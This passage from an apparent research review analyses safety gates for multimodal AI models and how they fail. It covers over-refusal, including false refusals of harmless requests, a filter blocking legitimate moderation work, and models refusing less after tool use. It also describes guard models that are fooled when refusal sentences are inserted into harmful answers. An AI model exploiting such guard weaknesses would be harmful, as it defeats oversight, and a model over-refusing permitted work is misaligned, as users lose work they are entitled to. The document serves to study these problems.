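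Dong and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely. On VLSBench, where the image carries a risk that the text does not mention, IGSR raised that share from 43.3% to 81.3% for GPT-4o, from 65.7% to 84.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 43.7% to 64.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. In an ablation on VLSBench's self-harm cases, prompting alone raised GPT-4o's score from 62.1% to 90.4%, and the fine-tuned describer brought it to 98.5%.

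Evidence on false refusals is limited. With IGSR, GPT-4o's score on XSTest fell from 91.6 to 89.5 and Gemini 2.5's from 73.0 to 70.5, which suggests a small increase in false refusals. But XSTest has no images, so it can't measure whether IGSR flags nonexistent risks in harmless scenes. The describer always has to fill in a field for a risky interpretation, and a test with closely matched safe and unsafe examples would show how often that leads the main model to refuse a harmless request.

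The automatic judge also missed some refusals. Under one attack, Qwen3-VL-Thinking seemed less safe with IGSR in some categories. Dong and colleagues read 100 of its supposed failures and found that 87 contained an explicit refusal, often inside a long safety explanation.

### Refusal wording that hides a harmful answer

Guard models that check answers can make the opposite mistake, judging a harmful answer safe because it contains a refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful answers. This should not have changed the verdict, since the harmful content was still there.

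One test of nine text-only guard models added refusal sentences to harmful answers. A model failed on an answer if any of three such sentences changed its correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful". WildGuard-7B caught 67.4% of the harmful answers before the sentences were added. With a refusal at the start, it failed on 37.7% of the harmful answers, more than half of those it had caught. Unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed only 0.7%. On a second test set, with the refusal at the end, the failure rate reached 59.4%.

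The likely cause is the training data. In WildGuard's training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". GuardReasoner's 1B and 8B versions failed on 21.7% and 16.0% of the answers. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers failed on about 5%, close to their rates with unrelated sentences.

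Feng and colleagues removed much of the problem without retraining by identifying the internal components that the shortcut depended on and switching them off. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the F1 score for detecting harmful answers barely changed (75.3% to 75.0%).

OutGuard could have the same weakness. Its labelling scheme treats 578 refusals and 269 warnings as safe, which together make up 63% of its safe examples. Its attention to individual tokens might help it find harmful text after an apology, but Li and Zhan report no test of this. An evaluator could insert refusals into harmful answers, rerun the model on them and count how many verdicts change.

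*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard that checks answers as they stream, points out that nearly every harmful answer in typical datasets is harmful from its first token. A guard can therefore score well on these datasets by judging only the prompt, but such a guard would bring back the false refusals that checking answers was supposed to prevent.

### Delay, access and actions that cannot be undone

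| Position | Access needed | Delay for the user | Harmful text already shown | Actions already taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The request | The check itself | None if blocked | None if blocked |
| During, using internal signals | Hidden states or token scores | Depends on when the gate decides | Depends on when the gate decides | Possible |
| During, using streamed text | The text and a way to stop it | Small | Possible | Possible |
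| After the full answer | The finished text | The whole answer and the check | None if held back | Possible |

A company that rents a closed model normally lacks the access needed to run OutGuard or SafeCoDe, but it can use COMIC, IGSR or a filter on finished text.

Published delays are hard to compare. IGSR increased GPT-4o's average time on MM-Vet from 12.7 to 16.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues report that SafeCoDe takes 1.15 to 1.24 times as long as generation alone, but that baseline already includes the image contrast, which requires extra computation for the noised picture, so the increase over an undefended model must be larger.

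Streaming guards are meant to act before an answer is complete. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a small vision-language guard that checks an answer as it appears and stops it if necessary. The paper's tests of answer-checking use five text datasets and only one with images, so they are limited evidence for multimodal use.

A streaming guard can stop an answer that would have been safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part. For example, it might stop a chemistry answer that begins by naming a dangerous reaction in order to warn against it. *FreoStream* (2026) treats stopping a safe answer too early as separate from a model's own over-refusal, since the model would have given a safe and useful answer if the guard hadn't interrupted it. When the guard stops too late, the application can retract the text, but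 the user may already have copied it.

The case for checking early is stronger when an assistant can take actions. Suppose a user asks it to follow step 3 in a screenshot, and step 3 is to delete an account. By the time a gate checks the final message, "Done", the account has been deleted. Hu and colleagues therefore limit their case for filtering answers to chat and recommend checks on inputs or actions for systems that use tools. Checking only the user's request is not enough either, because the assistant may later open a web page or document that contains harmful instructions. *HaloGuard 2.0* makes this point about material that enters the model's context from sources other than the user. An operator would need another check before each action that the assistant could not reverse.

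### Which results share models and tests

| Method | Models | Harmful tests | Harmless tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMIC | LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL | FigStep, JailBreakV-28K | MM-Vet |
| OutGuard | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen 3.5 | AdvBench, SafeBench, MM-SafetyBench, HADES, two other attacks | GQA, MM-Vet, XSTest with pictures |
| SafeCoDe | LLaVA-1.6, Idefics, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL-32B | MSSBench, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, HADES, MSTS | MSSBench, MOSSBench, MM-Vet and other ability tests |
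| IGSR | Twelve models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | VLSBench, MM-SafetyBench, HADES | MM-Vet, MMMU, XSTest |

The OutGuard, SafeCoDe and IGSR papers each compare their method with rivals on the same models and tests. Results from different papers are mostly not comparable, even when they use the same benchmark. All four methods have results involving MM-Vet, but OutGuard's figures count blocked exchanges and combine MM-Vet with MM-SafetyBench, while the others report ability scores. COMIC and SafeCoDe both cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.6 to almost zero (0.08% and 0.4%), so the difference between them is not meaningful.

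Studies can report conflicting results even for the same model and benchmark. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL with SafeCoDe handled 13.6% of the unsafe MSSBench chat cases and 96.5% of the safe ones. In the EchoSafe study, the same model handled 14.2% and 96.7% with no defence. SafeCoDe therefore improves on those cases only relative to Liu and colleagues' own baseline, and the published figures are not a sound basis for ranking it against EchoSafe.

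JudiAct allows a closer comparison for multimodal gates because its developers ran it both before and after the answer on the same MSSBench cases. It made more mistakes on safe embodied instructions when it ran after the answer, the opposite of what we would expect from Li and Zhan's argument.

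## Real posts and commercial systems: refusals outside built test sets

Many of the tests described so far contain similar numbers of safe and unsafe requests, and the attack tests contain only unsafe ones. In everyday use, harmful material is usually rare, so even a low false refusal rate can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones.

### Why a good gate can be wrong most of the times it refuses

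Suppose a gate refuses 95% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones. On a balanced test, 95% of its refusals are correct. Suppose the same gate then receives 10,000 items, 2.4% of them harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 228 | 488 | 716 |
| Let through | 12 | 9,272 | 9,284 |
| **All items** | 240 | 9,760 | 10,000 |

Share of refusals that are right = 228 ÷ 716 = 31.8%

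The gate still tells harmful items from harmless ones as well as before, with a contextual correctness rate of 95%. But its F1 score, which depends on the mix of items, falls from 95% to about 48%.

At this mix, the gate would have to refuse only 2.3% of harmless items for half of its refusals to be right, and about 0.26% for 90% to be right. A test with a few hundred harmless requests cannot confirm the lower rate. If only one item in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the original gate's refusals would be right.

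It is harder to establish how rare harmful requests are in a chat service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol will break the company's harassment policy. That forecast counts harmful outputs, and the model may decline many more harmful requests. OpenAI also left out conversations that included images.

### Real posts from Bluesky

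The 2.4% in the calculation comes from ModerationBench, a benchmark of real posts from the social network Bluesky. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts in four equal sets: random posts, posts labelled by Bluesky's moderation service, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts, 83.7% of the labelled posts, 34.6% of the similar unlabelled posts and none of the organisations' posts to be harmful. The models' published scores on random posts are consistent with a slightly smaller set of 988 posts, of which 24 (2.4%) were harmful.

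The models received either written instructions or examples. The instructions started with a short definition of each label, and some versions added the reasons behind Bluesky's policy, detailed rules on what each label covers, or both. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged.

In the other condition, models received the short definitions with ten posts for each of nine harm labels, plus ten safe posts. Majumdar and colleagues chose these examples in three ways:

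- *Random* examples are any posts that Bluesky had given the label.
- *Prototypical* examples are the posts closest to the label's average embedding, so they are typical of the category.
- *Contextual* examples are the labelled posts most similar to the post under review.

The table shows results on random posts, with the false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall. "Full policy" means definitions, reasons and detailed rules together.

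| Model and guidance | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | 67% | 1.3% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5, prototypical examples | 67% | 1.5% | 53% |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 67% | 2.3% | 42% |
| Gemma 4, prototypical examples | 92% | 5.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6, full policy | 58% | 3.2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6, prototypical examples | 88% | 5.8% | 27% |
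| Bluesky's own service | 12% | 0% | 100% |

Gemma 4 with prototypical examples performs much like the hypothetical gate in the calculation above, and fewer than a third of its flags are correct. Bluesky's own service produced no false positives here, but it caught only three of the 24 harmful posts. Because there are so few, each harmful post accounts for about four percentage points in the first column.

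Most of the other open models performed poorly when given examples. Qwen3.5 flagged about 3% of random posts when given the full policy and 21.8% when given prototypical examples. The set-up may explain part of that rise. To fit the examples into memory, Majumdar and colleagues split the harm labels for open models across three calls and flagged a post if any call flagged it, so each harmless post had three chances of a false alarm.

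### When similar examples mislead

Contextual examples worsened results the most in this test, even though they resemble the case at hand and are what a gate that retrieves labelled examples would normally supply. Compared with prototypical examples, they raised the share of random posts flagged from 28.1% to 55.1% for Gemma 3 and from 23.1% to 49.2% for Llama 4. Because nearly all random posts are harmless, most of the additional flags were false positives. Across ten models, the false positive rate rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. Gemini 3.5 was the exception, flagging fewer than 6% of random posts with every kind of example.

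The label "rude" accounted for the most mistakes. Models wrongly applied it 523 times with prototypical examples and 1,247 times with contextual ones. A friendly post that contains a swear word tends to retrieve insults that contain the same word, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that several models then match the surface wording or appearance. The safe examples probably did little to correct this because they came from organisations' accounts, where even the closest match may look nothing like a casual joke. Some of the harmful examples may also have been mislabelled, since the researchers disagreed with about one in six of Bluesky's labels on the moderated posts.

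On the moderated posts, the full policy worked as well as examples. Nearly all models given examples flagged more than 90% of these posts. With either kind of guidance, Gemini 3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 had F1 scores of 91% to 93%, but flagging every post would also have scored 91%. Despite the high scores, there was a good deal of over-flagging. Based on its precision and recall, Gemma 4 with the full policy flagged roughly 70% of the moderated posts that the researchers considered harmless.

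Specialised guard models did worse than general ones on random posts. Llama Guard 4, with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, caught half of the harmful posts and flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. Llama 4, the general model it is based on, caught 83% and flagged about 5%. Shieldstral, a guard designed to accept new policies, caught 96% but flagged about a third of the harmless posts, so only 7% of its flags were right. Majumdar and colleagues queried Shieldstral ten times per post, once for each label, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. Taking the highest of ten scores may have caused some of its false positives. COMIC similarly takes the highest of five.

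### Flagging a post and refusing a request

A flag on Bluesky labels a post but does not necessarily remove it. Bluesky allows consensual adult content, for example, if it carries the right label. The categories also differ from a chat service's. "Rude" accounts for 43% of the false positives in the example tests, but few chat services would refuse a request because a picture contained a rude sentence.

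A post also lacks the operation that a gate for a multimodal model has to judge, so the false positive rates on Bluesky posts do not predict how often a gate would refuse harmless requests. But precision falls in both tasks when harm is rare, and a gate that retrieves similar examples could well make the same mistakes.

One incident in the study involved refused requests, when the researchers asked models to classify posts. When the prompts included examples, Google's API blocked 11.4% of the moderated posts before Gemini 3.5 generated anything. With written instructions alone, Gemini left at most 0.7% of them unanswered. Half of the blocked posts carried one of three labels for sexual content or nudity, and the contextual examples may have added more explicit pictures to the prompt. Classifying posts is legitimate even when the material is explicit, so for a moderation service these would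 be false refusals. They suggest that the filter responded to the images rather than the task. GPT-5.6 refused none of the posts.

### Refusals by the system and by the model

The interface returned a code for each block, so the researchers could tell that Google's filter, not the model, had refused. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a test of unified models, which can both take in and produce text and images. For commercial products, it divides the refusal rate into system-level refusals, where safeguards around the model block the exchange, and model-level refusals, where the model itself declines.

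The split addresses the objection by Zhang, Guan and colleagues that published safety figures count the model's own refusals as the gate's. It also matters for reducing false refusals. A developer can loosen a filter without retraining the model, but that won't help if the model itself refuses what the filter lets through.

UniSAFE has 6,802 harmful scenarios, many built so that each image or instruction looks harmless by itself. Lee and colleagues adapted the same harmful goals to several tasks, which makes the tasks easier to compare. The attack success rate against GPT-5 was 5.5% on image-to-text tasks, 12.7% on multimodal understanding and 34.8% when the model had to combine several images into a new one. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 26.5%, 36.0% and 43.5%. Newer models have since replaced both.

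Lee and colleagues also published severity ratings, which can be used to estimate how often a model refused. A refusal scores 0, a harmless response 1 and a harmful one 2 or 3. On image-to-text tasks, GPT-5 averaged 0.42 and 5.5% of its responses were harmful, so it refused between 64% and 69% of the requests. The same calculation gives a refusal rate of 31% to 43% on multimodal understanding tasks, though most of the answers GPT-5 gave on them were harmless.

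A model can have a low attack success rate without refusing anything. Show-o, a small open model, had a rate of zero on image-to-text tasks and an average rating of 1.00, so it answered every request harmlessly, possibly because it was unable to do what the requests asked. Because every scenario in UniSAFE is harmful, none of these figures measures how often the systems refuse harmless requests.

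### Refusal when a model uses tools

Current models often examine an image with tools before they answer, for example by zooming in on part of it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., October 2026) reports that this makes them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

They tested 11 models on harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and HoliSafe. Each model answered directly in one condition, and in the other it could reason, call a tool, read the result and repeat these steps before answering. The tools were zooming, OCR, a program that lists what an image contains, and a sandbox for running code on the image. GPT-5.2 classified each response as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human judgments on 97 of 100 sampled responses.

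The table gives the share of harmful requests that selected models failed to refuse, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

All 11 models did worse with tools on all three benchmarks, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Turning on Gemini 3 Flash's built-in mode for inspecting images with tools also raised its failure rate, from 33.1% to 48.2%, so the researchers' own tool set-up was not the only cause.

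The tools' output seems to matter little. When zooming was the only tool, the failure rate was 34.0% with a working zoom and 34.2% with a fake one that returned the original image. Takehi and colleagues propose that the harmful request gets buried as tool results accumulate. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average, which supports this explanation. Failures were also more common after more tool calls, but that is weaker evidence because the models decided how often to use a tool, and a model that recognises a harmful request at once can refuse without inspecting the image further.

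These results suggest a risk in enlarging a doubtful region before refusing. If the answering model enlarges the region itself, it may read it correctly and then comply with a request it would otherwise have declined. A separate gate could inspect the region and pass on only a verdict, but Takehi and colleagues did not test this. They also used no harmless requests, so it is unclear whether tools made the models more permissive toward all requests or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

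### What developers publish

Developers' own reports contain some figures on image safety, but little that would allow anyone to calculate refusal accuracy for requests with images.

OpenAI's image-input test uses forbidden requests that combine text and a picture, and measures how often the response is safe, not how often the model refuses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, with a small, statistically insignificant decline on hateful content. A separate chart compares safe handling of harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra does better on both than its predecessors, but the chart does not separate requests with images from the rest.

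The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a −0.33% change in image-to-text safety from Gemini 3.0 Pro, based on an automated check against Google's content policies. Google adds that unjustified refusals remain low. Without the starting rate, an operator cannot tell from this change how often the model gives an unsafe answer.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives the most detailed account of a working gate, in a product that makes and edits images. A language model first checks the request against policy. A multimodal safety model then checks the text and any input images before generation, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger of two new image models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that the user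 would have seen.

The safeguards appear to have stopped 95% of the unsafe images (21.9 ÷ 22.99). That figure may be too high, because some requests are blocked before the model generates an image, and the image might have been acceptable. The published tests include no harmless editing requests, so the false refusal rate is unknown. OpenAI discusses false refusals more directly in the GPT-5.6 card, though for cybersecurity rather than images. It warns that safeguards blocking about ten times more potentially harmful activity can get in the way of legitimate users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

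None of these accounts of image safety describes a gate that identifies which part of an image a request refers to. The closest is in ChatGPT Images 2.5, where OpenAI checks prompts and input images together to catch malicious edits. A multimodal safety model may identify the region internally when a user asks to change "this", but OpenAI describes no separate step for this and reports no test of whether the model picks the right region.
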